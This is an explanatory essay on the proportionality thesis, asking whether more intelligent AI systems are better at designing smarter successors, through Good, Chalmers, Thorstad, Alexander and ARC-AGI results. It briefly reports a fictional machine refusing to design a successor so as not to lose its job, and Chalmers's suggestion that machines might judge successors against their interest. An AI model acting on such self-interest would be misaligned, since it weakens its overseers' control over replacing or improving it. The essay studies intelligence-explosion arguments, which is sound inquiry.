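# Is intelligence the same as design capacity? Whether smarter agents are better at building smarter agents

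## The claim that smarter machines will build smarter machines

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of systems designs a more intelligent one. Statisticians, philosophers and AI researchers have discussed the possibility since the 1960s. The usual argument for it depends on the assumption that a more intelligent system is also better at designing intelligent systems. Intelligence and skill at design are different things, and whether they rise together is a question of fact, though the assumption seems natural because designing a machine is intellectual work.

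In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers used the name "proportionality thesis" for the assumption that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The philosopher David Thorstad objected in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that many of Alan Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less capable of designing such systems.

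### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

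Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that beats people at every intellectual activity, and he counted designing machines as one of those activities. A machine that was superb at physics, law and chess but mediocre at designing computers would therefore not be ultraintelligent. The step from ultraintelligence to better design is valid, but only because his definition already includes the conclusion, and Good did not argue that clever machines make good designers. It remains open whether a machine that people call more intelligent on other grounds, such as solving a wider range of problems or learning faster, would also be a better designer.

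Good's definition also covers only the first generation. It compares the machine with people, so it guarantees that the first ultraintelligent machine designs better than its human makers. An explosion also requires the second machine to be a better designer than the first, and the third than the second. A machine could surpass its maker in many respects and be no better at design. Chalmers, restating the argument, covers these later generations with the words "by similar reasoning", but this step requires the claim that extra intelligence brings extra skill at design.

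Some writers avoid the problem, at least for the first step, by starting from design capacity itself. Magnus Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a version of the argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that begins once programmers have built an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design". But on this version, evidence that AI systems are becoming more intelligent in general is not, by itself, evidence that an intelligence explosion is near. One would have to know how good they are at AI design in particular.

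### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers divides the argument into premises, which shows exactly where the assumption enters. "AI" is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. Each applies provided that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their capacities. Chalmers allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step.

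Chalmers argues for human-level AI on the grounds that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Another argument is that if evolution produced human intelligence without forethought, then people, who have forethought, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Neither argument involves a comparison between cleverer and less clever designers. The evolutionary argument is a little awkward for anyone who thinks that making intelligence takes intelligence, since evolution has none. Chalmers deals with this by reserving the word "creation" for something more direct than variation and selection over millions of years.

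The step from AI to AI+ also does not need a link between intelligence and design. It needs what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since, as Chalmers notes, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is doubtful as well, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning looks extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithms or run them for longer. The people who built the AI can make these improvements without its help. Good had similarly guessed in passing that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one.

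Recent history gives this step some support. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs AI tests, reports that language models kept improving on benchmarks from 2019 to 2024 with no further change of architecture, purely because developers increased the training data and computing power. These gains did not require any machine to become a better designer.

Only the step from AI+ (beyond human level) to AI++ (superintelligence) depends on the link between intelligence and design capacity. In Chalmers's argument, AI₀ creates AI₁, the first machine beyond human level, which is more intelligent than AI₀ by some amount δ. AI₁ then creates AI₂, which is more intelligent than AI₁ by at least δ, AI₂ creates AI₃, and so on until the gains add up to superintelligence. The chain depends on the claim that a machine significantly more intelligent than its maker can create a machine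 significantly more intelligent than any its maker could create.

Suppose the claim is false, and AI₂ is more intelligent than AI₁ but no better at design. If AI₂ was already the best machine AI₁ could make, then the best machine AI₂ can make is no more intelligent than AI₂ itself, and the improvement stops. Chalmers calls the claim the most crucial assumption in the argument, and one of the ways he says it might fail is that "systems that are more intelligent need not be better designers".

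People might still reach superintelligence by extending their own methods step by step, with machines as tools. This process would differ from the one Good described, and there would be less reason to expect it to speed up.

### Three senses of intelligence

All of this assumes that systems can be compared by intelligence. Thorstad observes that Good's argument reads most naturally if there is an unambiguous concept of general intelligence that applies to machines, and grants this for the sake of argument. Chalmers stipulates that only behaviour counts, so a machine that behaves intelligently is intelligent for the purposes of his argument whether or not it is conscious. He also excludes speed, so a machine that thinks the same thoughts twice as fast is no more intelligent. Within those limits, "intelligence" still has at least three senses, and its link to design looks different in each.

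The oldest of them comes from testing people. When a large group takes a varied set of mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. Psychologists account for these correlations with a statistical factor, the general factor or *g*. According to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, *g* appears in different batteries of tests, and two diverse batteries rank the same people in much the same order. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* reports that *g* usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in intelligence tests. Psychologists disagree about what explains it. Most treat *g* as a real attribute that causes people to do well or badly, but it could also be a summary of the scores with no single cause.

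*g* accounts for roughly half of the variation in test scores. Narrower abilities account for the rest, and skill at design might depend heavily on those. *g* also describes differences among people, and Chalmers warns that capacities that go together in humans need not go together in artificial systems. Even a strong correlation between *g* and inventiveness in people would therefore not establish whether the same holds for machines.

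AI researchers more often mean performance over many tasks. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) gives a formula for this, under the name "adaptive reach":

$$A(\pi;\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim \mu}\left[S_e(\pi)\right]$$

Here π is the system, *e* is a task or environment, and *S* is the probability that the system succeeds at it. The symbol μ stands for the set of tasks and their weights, so *A* is the system's weighted average success rate.

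Whether higher intelligence brings better design then depends on μ. A system might succeed half the time at each of a hundred equally weighted tasks, one of which is designing AI systems. If its success rate rises to 80 percent on the other ninety-nine and stays the same on design, its score climbs from 0.50 to just under 0.80, a large gain in intelligence with no gain in design. If the tasks were mainly AI design, higher intelligence would bring better design more or less by definition, much as in Good's argument. Good avoided averages by requiring the machine to outperform humans at every activity. From here on, "intelligence" means performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, of which AI design is at most a small part, because this definition makes the link to design neither trivial nor hopelessly vague.

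In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, accounting for its prior knowledge and practice, rather than how well it performs. If two systems end up equally good at a game, the one that needed less prior knowledge and practice is more intelligent by this definition. Thorstad offers it as one way to make talk about growing machine intelligence precise.

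Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 benchmark applies the idea. The player faces an unfamiliar puzzle game on a coloured grid, without instructions or a stated goal, and scores higher by using fewer moves. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9 percent in its best set-up, and that at its highest reasoning setting it used fewer moves than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels.

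*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a typical weakness of each of these last two approaches. Definitions by performance can be so loose that existing systems trivially pass as general intelligences, while a definition by learning efficiency can be too narrow, so that the test measures aptitude for only one class of puzzle.

The two kinds of measure can also give different results for the same system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, scored so low on simple puzzle games. Part of the explanation was that the official test software did not keep the model's earlier reasoning. The score tripled once OpenAI enabled two settings, one to retain the reasoning and one to condense long histories. The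 episode is therefore weak evidence that a model can be good at mathematics but slow to learn, and better evidence that a score depends on both the model and its harness, the code around the model that manages its tools, memory, search and checks. GPT-6 Astra's best score was likewise only 62.7 percent in a plainer harness.

None of these tests measures the ability to build AI systems. After Astra's near-perfect result, ARC Prize was still exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help improve AI systems and the improvements help with the next round.

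### Design capacity and its exercise

An agent's design capacity is how good a system it could create, given the motivation and reasonable circumstances. Unless otherwise specified, "good" here means intelligent. The two conditions follow Chalmers, who holds that an agent with the capacity to do something will do it if it is sufficiently motivated and the circumstances are reasonably favourable. An agent can therefore have a capacity that it never uses.

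Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. The refusal does not reduce the machine's design capacity. Good did not think it would cause a long delay, as the machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers takes the possibility more seriously. People might decide against building more intelligent machines or forbid it, and the machines might conclude that successors are not in their interest. Chalmers considers a lack of will the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, ahead of disasters, shortages and any failure of the proportionality thesis.

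The distinction matters for evidence because we can observe only the systems that agents have actually built. A brilliant person who never built a thinking machine may have been unable to, or may have preferred to work on something else. Resources make the distinction harder to draw. An engineer with an excellent plan for an AI model and no computers to train it on could count as a capable designer in bad circumstances, or as someone who lacks the capacity. Chalmers concedes that resource limits might count as limits on either capacity or circumstances, and says that this will not matter much for his 2010 argument. It matters much more for modern AI, where building a system depends heavily on computing power.

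### How people make an AI model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training the network, not by hand. They first choose an architecture, the pattern of calculations that the network performs. For language models this has usually been some form of the transformer, published in 2017. They then collect and clean huge amounts of text and other data, and run a training procedure in which the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text and the weights are adjusted to improve its predictions. This takes a vast amount of computing power, or compute. In a later stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and the training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The ARC Prize Foundation points out that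 assembling the knowledge and the checking programs for a new field is expensive. Developers also write the harness. At every stage they face choices that theory does not settle, such as the mix of data or the size of the network, so they try ideas on small models, test the ones that work at larger scale and evaluate the result.

Good foresaw much of this in 1965. He predicted a very large artificial neural net, taught partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and expected its designers to find the right parameters by "speculation, theory, and experiment".

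*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, December 2026) describes in detail how a small project built an entry for a competition that allowed no internet access and only modest hardware. The project started with an openly available model with 176 billion weights, which was too big to leave room for many simultaneous sessions on that hardware. It cut out some of the network's specialised parts, stored many of the remaining weights at a coarse three bits each, and trained the compressed model to limit the damage. It also added a small model that drafts text ahead of the main one to save time, further training by reinforcement learning, and a harness in which agents write down the rules of a game as they confirm them. The best entries scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the series, and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary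 design and training choices rather than any single component.

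## The proportionality thesis stated exactly

Chalmers's crucial assumption is that a machine significantly more intelligent than its maker can create a system significantly more intelligent than any its maker could create. This compares the best products of two designers, but it also implies that the machine can create a system significantly more intelligent than itself, because the machine is one of the things its maker could create.

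The arithmetic depends on whether δ, the smallest step that counts as significant, is a difference or a ratio. Starting from 100, a difference of 10 points gives 110, 120 and 130 over the next three generations, while a ratio of 1.1 gives 110, 121 and 133. Chalmers begins with a difference, then suggests using a ratio and defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. This answers the objection that the steps might never add up to superintelligence, because 49 steps of 10 percent multiply intelligence by more than 100.

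### A version that does without intelligence

Chalmers restates the argument for people who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. He replaces intelligence with G, any cognitive capacity that can be compared between systems, such as programming ability. G(x) is a positive number that increases with how much of the capacity a system x has. He then defines G′(x) ("G prime of x") as the highest value of G among the systems that x has the capacity to create. If a programmer scores 100 and the best automatic programmer they could build would score 90, their G is 100 and their G′ is 90. G′ is therefore design capacity, with products rated by their G.

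The next step is to say what it means for one capacity to rise with another. G *strictly tracks* a quantity H if, for any two systems *a* and *b*,

$$G(a) > G(b) \;\Rightarrow\; \frac{H(a)}{H(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

A system with twice the G must have at least twice the H. *Loose* tracking requires only that, for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system exceeds that level of H. A huge rise in G might then bring only a small rise in H.

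G is *self-amplifying* relative to a starting agent *x* if two conditions hold. First, *x* can create a system with more G than it has, so G′(x) > G(x). Second, G strictly tracks G′ in all the systems "downstream" of *x*, meaning those that *x* creates, those that they create, and so on, with G rising each time. Rearranging the inequality shows that the second condition requires G′/G, the factor by which a system's creation can exceed it in G, never to fall as G rises.

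The induction starts with people as AI₀. Say that people have a G of 100 and create AI₁, with a G of 110, so that δ is 1.1. AI₁ has 1.1 times the G of its makers. By strict tracking, the best system it can create has at least 1.1 times the G of the best system that people can create. That human best is at least 110, because people created AI₁. AI₁ can therefore create an AI₂ with a G of at least 121. Repeating the reasoning gives 133 for AI₃, and in general

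$$G(\mathrm{AI}_n) \ge \delta^n\, G(\mathrm{AI}_0)$$

Since δ is greater than 1, G eventually passes any level, provided that each system uses its capacity.

This concerns only G, which might be of little interest in itself. Chalmers adds the premise that G loosely tracks some capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science. Loose tracking is enough, though it can lengthen the chain. If a 100-fold rise in H takes a 1,000-fold rise in G, and each generation raises G by 10 percent, the chain needs 73 generations.

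The restatement still needs a link between intelligence and design, but moves it to a different premise. If G is intelligence, the link is in the first premise, since intelligence must strictly track the capacity to create intelligent systems. If G is skill at designing AI systems, the first premise is about design alone, and the second premise contains a weaker link, because great skill at design must then bring intelligence at other things. Chalmers weakens this further by allowing G to track the capacity to *create* systems with H. In his example, skill at design probably does not make a designer happy, but it might well help the designer create happy systems. Similarly, an AI system that was good only at AI design might still be able to build one that was excellent at physics.

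### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Smarter machines will build smarter machines" can mean that smarter agents are better designers, that they can design something smarter than themselves, or that their gains as designers are proportionate to their gains in intelligence. The argument needs all three, but the first can be true while the others are false. The table gives the intelligence of the best system a designer could create under each of four made-up rules.

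| Designer's intelligence | Better designers, but never their own equals | Proportionate gains, but never their own equals | Can outdo themselves at first, with shrinking gains | Can outdo themselves, with proportionate gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 110 | 110 |
| 200 | 135 | 180 | 160 | 220 |
| 400 | 225 | 360 | 260 | 440 |

A smarter designer creates a better system in every column, but only the last column gives an explosion. Where designers always create systems less capable than themselves, capability falls with each generation, even when the gains are perfectly proportionate. Chalmers calls this possibility a failure of takeoff. In the column with shrinking gains, a designer at 100 creates a system at 110, which creates one at 115, then 117.5, and the series never gets past 120. Designers at 200 and 400 create much better systems than the designer at 100 does, but those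 systems are less capable than their designers.

Evidence for one claim therefore need not support the others. If clever engineers build better chess computers than dull ones, then smarter agents are better designers, at least in that field. That would not show that anyone can build a machine with more general intelligence than their own, or that such a machine would be a proportionately better designer.

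None of this is about speed, but an intelligence explosion has to be fast. Suppose that a designer at level *x* needs *y*²/*x* years to build a system at level *y*. A level-10 designer needs about 12 years to build a level-11 system, and a level-20 designer could build the same system in about 6. But the level-20 designer needs about 22 years to build a level-21 system. Progress slows down even though each designer is better than the last and can build a system better than itself. Chalmers supports the claim about speed with a separate premise, that later systems will run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

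### Shrinking gains and missing links

Chalmers lists diminishing returns as one of the ways the thesis might fail. A 10 percent increase in intelligence might yield only a 5 percent increase at the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Starting from 100, intelligence would rise to 110, 115.5 and 118.4, and level off about 21 percent above the start. If every generation gained 10 percent instead, the third would exceed that ceiling, and intelligence would grow about 117-fold in 50 generations. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to the AI researcher Toby Walsh, quotes him making the same point, that a system might improve itself infinitely many times while the total change in its intelligence stayed bounded.

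Intelligence does not always level off when the gains shrink. If the gains are 10 percent, 5 percent, 3.3 percent, 2.5 percent and so on, with the nth gain equal to 10/n percent, intelligence grows without limit. But for practical purposes this is not an explosion either, because intelligence is only 56 percent above its starting level after 50 generations and takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ generations to reach 100 times that level.

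Another AI researcher, Drew McDermott, objected that Chalmers's argument is unsound because a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that the argument defines each step as an increase of at least δ, so smaller increases do not count. The reply is correct, but it leaves open whether systems will always be able to take another step of that size.

Chalmers argues for that claim by appealing to plausibility. He expects a 10 percent increase in intelligence-related capacities to bring all sorts of breakthroughs, and so an increase of more than 10 percent in the next generation, and he points to how much more Turing designed than an average person. He considers the worry that gradual improvement could get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves. He thinks this is less likely because designs can vary along so many dimensions, and because a designer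 can also jump to a promising design that is quite different from the current one. These are reasons to think that there is room for improvement above human intelligence, but they provide little evidence about the rate at which a designer's gains would change along the way. Chalmers later wrote that he had no knockdown argument for the thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article had focused on it.

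A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered what might be a parody of Good's argument. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, though hardly anyone expects one. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and that the limits of the human brain would eventually reduce the gains. He adds that AI design may differ in these respects. It could differ because engineers can change the machine they are improving far more than a teacher can change a pupil's brain. But the case for a difference has to rest on facts about AI design, since the form of Good's argument fits both cases equally well.

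The thesis can also fail because intelligence and design capacity are unrelated. With diminishing returns, a more intelligent system is still a better designer, but not by enough. If the two are unrelated, a system with an intelligence of 150 might be a worse designer than one with an intelligence of 120. Walsh describes something closer to this second failure when he complains that believers in the singularity confuse the intelligence to do a task with the capability to improve that intelligence.

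The two failures have different consequences. If returns diminish, speed and numbers can partly make up for them. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, which would be far beyond us even if it were no cleverer than the project's scientists. If the link between intelligence and design capacity is missing, making systems more intelligent may not make them better designers, but systems that are good at design could still build systems that are better at it. Comparing designers of different intelligence on similar problems with similar resources would test the link. Tracking the gains over successive rounds of improvement would test for diminishing returns, and evidence that ideas get harder to find is relevant to this second test.

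### The choice of scale

"Proportionate" has a definite meaning only relative to a scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one.

Replacing each number in the steady series 100, 110, 121 and so on with its base-10 logarithm gives 2.000, 2.041, 2.083. This new series rises by the same amount each generation, so its percentage gains shrink and strict tracking fails. After 50 generations of the same machines, the original measure has grown 117-fold, while the new one has only about doubled, to 4.07. Conversely, taking the exponential of a measure that rises by equal amounts gives one that rises by equal percentages, so strict tracking holds.

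Chess ratings show that this is a practical problem. Chess computers' Elo ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years while computing capacity grew exponentially. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy suggested that designing better machines might be like chess, with exponential improvements in the inputs producing only linear gains. Some readers replied that a linear rise in Elo is really an exponential rise in quality, an objection that the Center's blog post *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) discusses.

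*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A player rated 100 points above another should win 64 percent of the time, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. Chess programs have improved linearly in Elo and exponentially in the basic measure, and it is unclear which describes their progress better. A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites linear gains in chess, Go and protein folding as evidence that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, but that evidence is open to the same doubt.

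Changing the scale doesn't affect the claims that smarter agents are better designers and that they can design something smarter than themselves, as long as the new scale keeps systems in the same order. Only the claim about proportionate gains depends on the numbers. Unlimited growth is still unlimited on a logarithmic scale, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, but not on every scale. For example, a machine's average time between mistakes could go to infinity while its success rate only approached 100 percent.

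Chalmers allows only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive ones, so that people would recognise a system with a very high score as far beyond human intelligence. This rules out the most contrived scales but does not settle much about rates, because people have firm intuitions that a human is far more intelligent than a mouse and hardly any about whether one system is 10 percent more intelligent than another. Counting generations seems better. If each machine creates the next, and the fortieth is recognisably superintelligent, it took forty generations on any scale.

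### Weaker versions of the thesis

Chalmers does not need the thesis to hold for every possible system or for unlimited increases in intelligence, and he offers several ways to weaken it. One is to restrict it to systems with some property φ, such as belonging to a particular family of architectures. The argument then requires only that people can create a system with φ that is more intelligent than humans, and that each system with φ can create a more intelligent one that also has φ. It would still work if greater intelligence did not bring greater design ability in humans or in machines without φ.

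The successor must also belong to the class. If a neural network designed something more intelligent that worked on entirely different principles, the new system might not be a good designer itself. The restriction also makes the thesis harder to test, because if one kind of system fails, another might still succeed. Anyone predicting an explosion would have to name the class and show that its members have the property.

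The thesis can also be limited to one value of δ and to some number of generations, say 100, as long as that many steps reach superintelligence. The thesis can then hold despite diminishing returns, if they set in late enough. Alternatively, two capacities might amplify each other. Programming ability might not lead to much better programmers on its own, but might lead to improvements in both programming and scientific ability when the two are combined.

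### Proofs that no agent can design its superior

All these versions would fail at the first step if no agent could design something more intelligent than itself. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) gives a mathematical proof that lends some support to this idea. The agents in the proof only state facts that they know. They have unlimited time, never make mistakes and draw every logical consequence of what they know.

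Alexander measures agents' intelligence with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is followed by ω + 1 and, much later, by ω × 2 and ω². A computer program can stand for an ordinal. A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0. If a program prints only programs that stand for ordinals, it stands for the smallest ordinal above all of theirs, so a program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever stands for ω. Alexander conjectures that inventing programs for ever larger ordinals takes ever more intelligence, because each new leap needs a pattern that earlier methods did not cover. An agent can recognise some programs as standing for ordinals, and its intelligence is the smallest ordinal above all the ordinals those programs stand for.

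Roughly speaking, one agent "totally endorses" another if it knows the other's code and knows that everything the other knows is true. Alexander proves that an agent is always more intelligent than any agent it totally endorses. Suppose A totally endorses B. Because A knows B's code, A can write a program that prints every program B recognises as standing for an ordinal. Because A knows that everything B knows is true, A knows that all the printed programs do stand for ordinals. A therefore recognises that its new program also stands for an ordinal, one larger than any B recognises, so A is more intelligent than B.

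Alexander applies this to machine design. A designer presumably knows its machine's code, and if it wants the machine to be intelligent, it will also make sure the machine believes no mathematical falsehoods. The designer then totally endorses the machine, so the machine must be less intelligent than the designer. For readers who reject the ordinal measure, Alexander offers a second result stated without it: there is no infinite chain of agents in which each totally endorses the next.

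The weakest step is from designing a machine to knowing that it is truthful. Developers can try to build a system that believes no falsehoods without knowing whether they have succeeded, and the developers of modern AI models know that their models make mistakes. A program can also copy itself, and the copy is exactly as intelligent as the original, but by Alexander's theorem the original cannot totally endorse the copy. So an agent can create its equal without meeting the conditions of the proof, and the proof gives no reason to think that it could not create its superior in the same way.

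Alexander considers the objection that a machine may learn things after its creation that its designer does not know. He answers that the machine will have made only finitely many observations at any given time, which we could share with the designer. But the designer who then counts as more intelligent is one who has received everything the machine learned. Without that information, the original designer might still fall behind.

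The assumption of unlimited time matters just as much. Someone who writes a chess program could in principle work out all its moves by hand, given enough time, and still lose to it in a game. If intelligence is performance across a wide range of tasks, which people and machines have to complete in finite time, an agent can rank higher on Alexander's measure and be less intelligent. The result that doesn't use the measure is less open to objection, but it is weaker because it rules out only infinite chains, and Chalmers's argument needs no more than about 100 generations.

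Alexander also points out a loophole. Two designers could each write part of a machine and keep it secret from the other. Neither would know the whole code, so the theorem would not apply and the machine could be more intelligent than both. He concludes only that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion", and the theorem supports nothing stronger.

According to Chalmers, the philosopher and AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that an intelligence explosion that starts from ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can compute anything an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory. Mathematicians have also described more powerful machines, such as ones that complete infinitely many steps. Bringsjord argues that a system at the Turing level can never create one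 at the higher level.

Chalmers's best reply is that intelligence does not depend on computational class. If humans are at the Turing level, so are mice, apes, average people and Einstein. Bringsjord gives no reason to think Einstein is near the top, so there could be plenty of room for superintelligence within the same class. Chalmers also doubts that the barrier between classes would hold. The theory covers only machines limited to their own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an AI system that could observe and manipulate them might use them to build a more powerful machine.

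Bringsjord also argued that humans are already at the higher level, which would put even human-level AI out of reach. Chalmers sees little reason to believe this about humans. If it were true, our intelligence would presumably depend on natural processes that go beyond Turing machines, and engineers could try to build those processes into an artificial system.

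## The objection from Turing's cleverer contemporaries

No proof rules out an agent that designs its own superior, so the case for the proportionality thesis has to come from evidence about designers. Chalmers offers one piece of historical evidence, which is that even among humans, "relatively small differences in design capacities" seem to lead to large differences in what people design. His example is the difference between Turing and an average human, which led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

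Thorstad calls this the observational argument. He objects that the comparison covers only one early moment in the history of computing, and that it moves from a claim about design capacity to a claim about intelligence without justification.

### One moment in the history of computing

Thorstad grants that the thesis may have held at some points in the history of AI, but he denies that it will continue to hold through a long process of self-improvement. A single comparison cannot show that it will. Turing also worked before other researchers had made the easiest discoveries. Early research in a field often brings constant or even increasing returns, which may fall later.

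A single comparison also isn't enough to detect shrinking gains. In the earlier example of a series that never gets past 120, a designer at 200 still creates a much better system than a designer at 100.

The comparison also lacks a usable ratio. Proportionality relates how much better one designer is than another to how much better the first one's products are. An average person designed no computer, and any working machine, whether superb or barely running, is infinitely better than nothing. Comparing two designers who had each built a computer would be more informative.

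These points count against a long series of proportionate gains, but not against the more modest claim that smarter agents are better designers, which Thorstad challenges in his other objection.

### From design capacity to intelligence

The thesis is about intelligence, but Chalmers's example is about design capacity. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were cleverer than Turing, so anyone who uses the example to support the thesis would have to explain why they lacked his design capacity.

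The slide between intelligence and design capacity is easy to miss because the word "small" sounds right. Turing and an average person are close in intelligence on a scale that runs from a mouse to a superintelligence, but it is not obvious that they are close in their ability to design computers. The example is impressive only if a small difference between people produced a large difference between their products, and the difference between people is plausibly small only if it is a difference in intelligence.

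Chalmers was aware of the distinction. He gives the example while discussing diminishing returns, where the issue is how much products improve as their designers do. In his reply to commentators, he again describes the point as one about differences in design capacity. He also lists a poor correlation between intelligence and design capacity as a separate way the thesis could fail. But apart from the Turing example, he offers no historical evidence that the correlation is good.

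### The cleverer colleague

Thorstad's remark takes up one sentence, but it contains a thought experiment that could refute the thesis outright. Its steps are as follows.

1. The thesis covers people such as Turing. Of any two agents that it covers, the one that is significantly more intelligent can create a significantly more intelligent system than the other can.
2. Turing had a colleague who was significantly more intelligent than Turing.
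3. Even with the motivation and in reasonable circumstances, this colleague could not have designed anything as good as Turing could.
4. The thesis is therefore false.

The second premise requires a standard of intelligence that leaves out achievements in design. Someone who treats the design of an early computer as proof of supreme intelligence will deny that Turing had any cleverer colleagues, but that makes the link between intelligence and design capacity true by definition, as in Good's argument. The colleagues must also be "significantly" cleverer, because Chalmers's claim concerns steps of at least δ, and a smaller difference would not provide a counterexample.

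Thorstad names no such colleague and cites no test scores. He relies on readers to find the description plausible, and most probably will, since they can think of brilliant mathematicians and physicists of the period who seem unlikely computer designers. But the thesis is a claim about how agents actually turn out, so refuting it requires a real colleague. An imaginary one would be enough if the thesis said that intelligence necessarily brings design capacity.

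How much the thought experiment refutes depends on how many such colleagues there were. A single one is enough to refute Chalmers's statement of the thesis, because it contains the word "always". But one colleague does not refute a claim about tendencies, just as one short basketball star does not show that height is useless in basketball.

Thorstad's own version sounds more damaging because it has many such colleagues. But even if most people cleverer than Turing were worse designers, that would not show that intelligence has little to do with design. Turing is in the example because he was an exceptional designer, so almost everyone is a worse designer than he was, including almost everyone who is cleverer.

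A third version has two people of equal intelligence and unequal design capacity, which shows that something besides intelligence affects design. This does not contradict the formal thesis, since strict tracking applies only when one agent is more intelligent than the other, but it makes the thesis harder to believe. Suppose Turing and a colleague both have an intelligence of 140, and the best system Turing can create rates 100 while the best his colleague can create rates 50. Strict tracking applies to Turing as well as to the colleague, so everyone at 141 must be able to create a system that rates at least 100.7. The thesis therefore allows variation among equals only if every person at the next level up outdoes the best designer at this one, which is not credible if people at all levels of intelligence differ widely as designers.

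### What a correlation allows

Some invented numbers show how a strong tendency can coexist with many cleverer but less capable colleagues. Let IQ stand in for intelligence, although it is a narrower measure, based on mental tests, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Assume that IQ and design capacity each follow a bell curve and that together they have a bivariate normal distribution with correlation *r*. For people whose design capacity is *d* standard deviations above average, the expected IQ is

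$$100 + 15\,r\,d$$

Only about 32 people in a million are four or more standard deviations above average. If Turing was exactly at *d* = 4, the expected IQ of a designer at his level is 100 + 15 × 0.4 × 4 = 124 with a correlation of 0.4, and 142 with a correlation of 0.7. An individual's IQ could be well above or below these figures, since the standard deviation around them is 13.7 points and 10.7 points respectively. The table shows how many people are above the expected value, which is used as an example and need not have been Turing's actual IQ.

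| | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected IQ of the designer | 124 | 142 | 154 |
| People per million with a higher IQ | 54,800 | 2,555 | 159 |
| Those among them who design at least as well | 17 | 19 | 21 |
| Share of them who are worse designers | 99.97% | 99.3% | 87% |

Even if intelligence and design ability had a correlation of 0.9, which would be extraordinarily high for two human abilities, 87 percent of the people cleverer than the designer would be worse at design. Observing that most of Turing's cleverer contemporaries were worse designers therefore hardly helps us distinguish a weak link from a very strong one.

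Under the same assumptions, intelligence has a large effect. With a correlation of 0.4, someone with an IQ of 130 is about 38 times as likely as someone with an IQ of 100 to reach Turing's level as a designer. With a correlation of 0.7, they are roughly 13,000 times as likely. Comparing the chances of people at different levels of intelligence in this way measures how much intelligence helps. Starting from the best designer and looking for cleverer people does not measure this, and it makes the link look weak.

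If the correlation between intelligence and design ability is 0.4, the cleverer of two people picked at random is the better designer 63 percent of the time. If it is 0.7, the figure is 75 percent. On either assumption, it is common for one colleague to be cleverer than another but worse at design.

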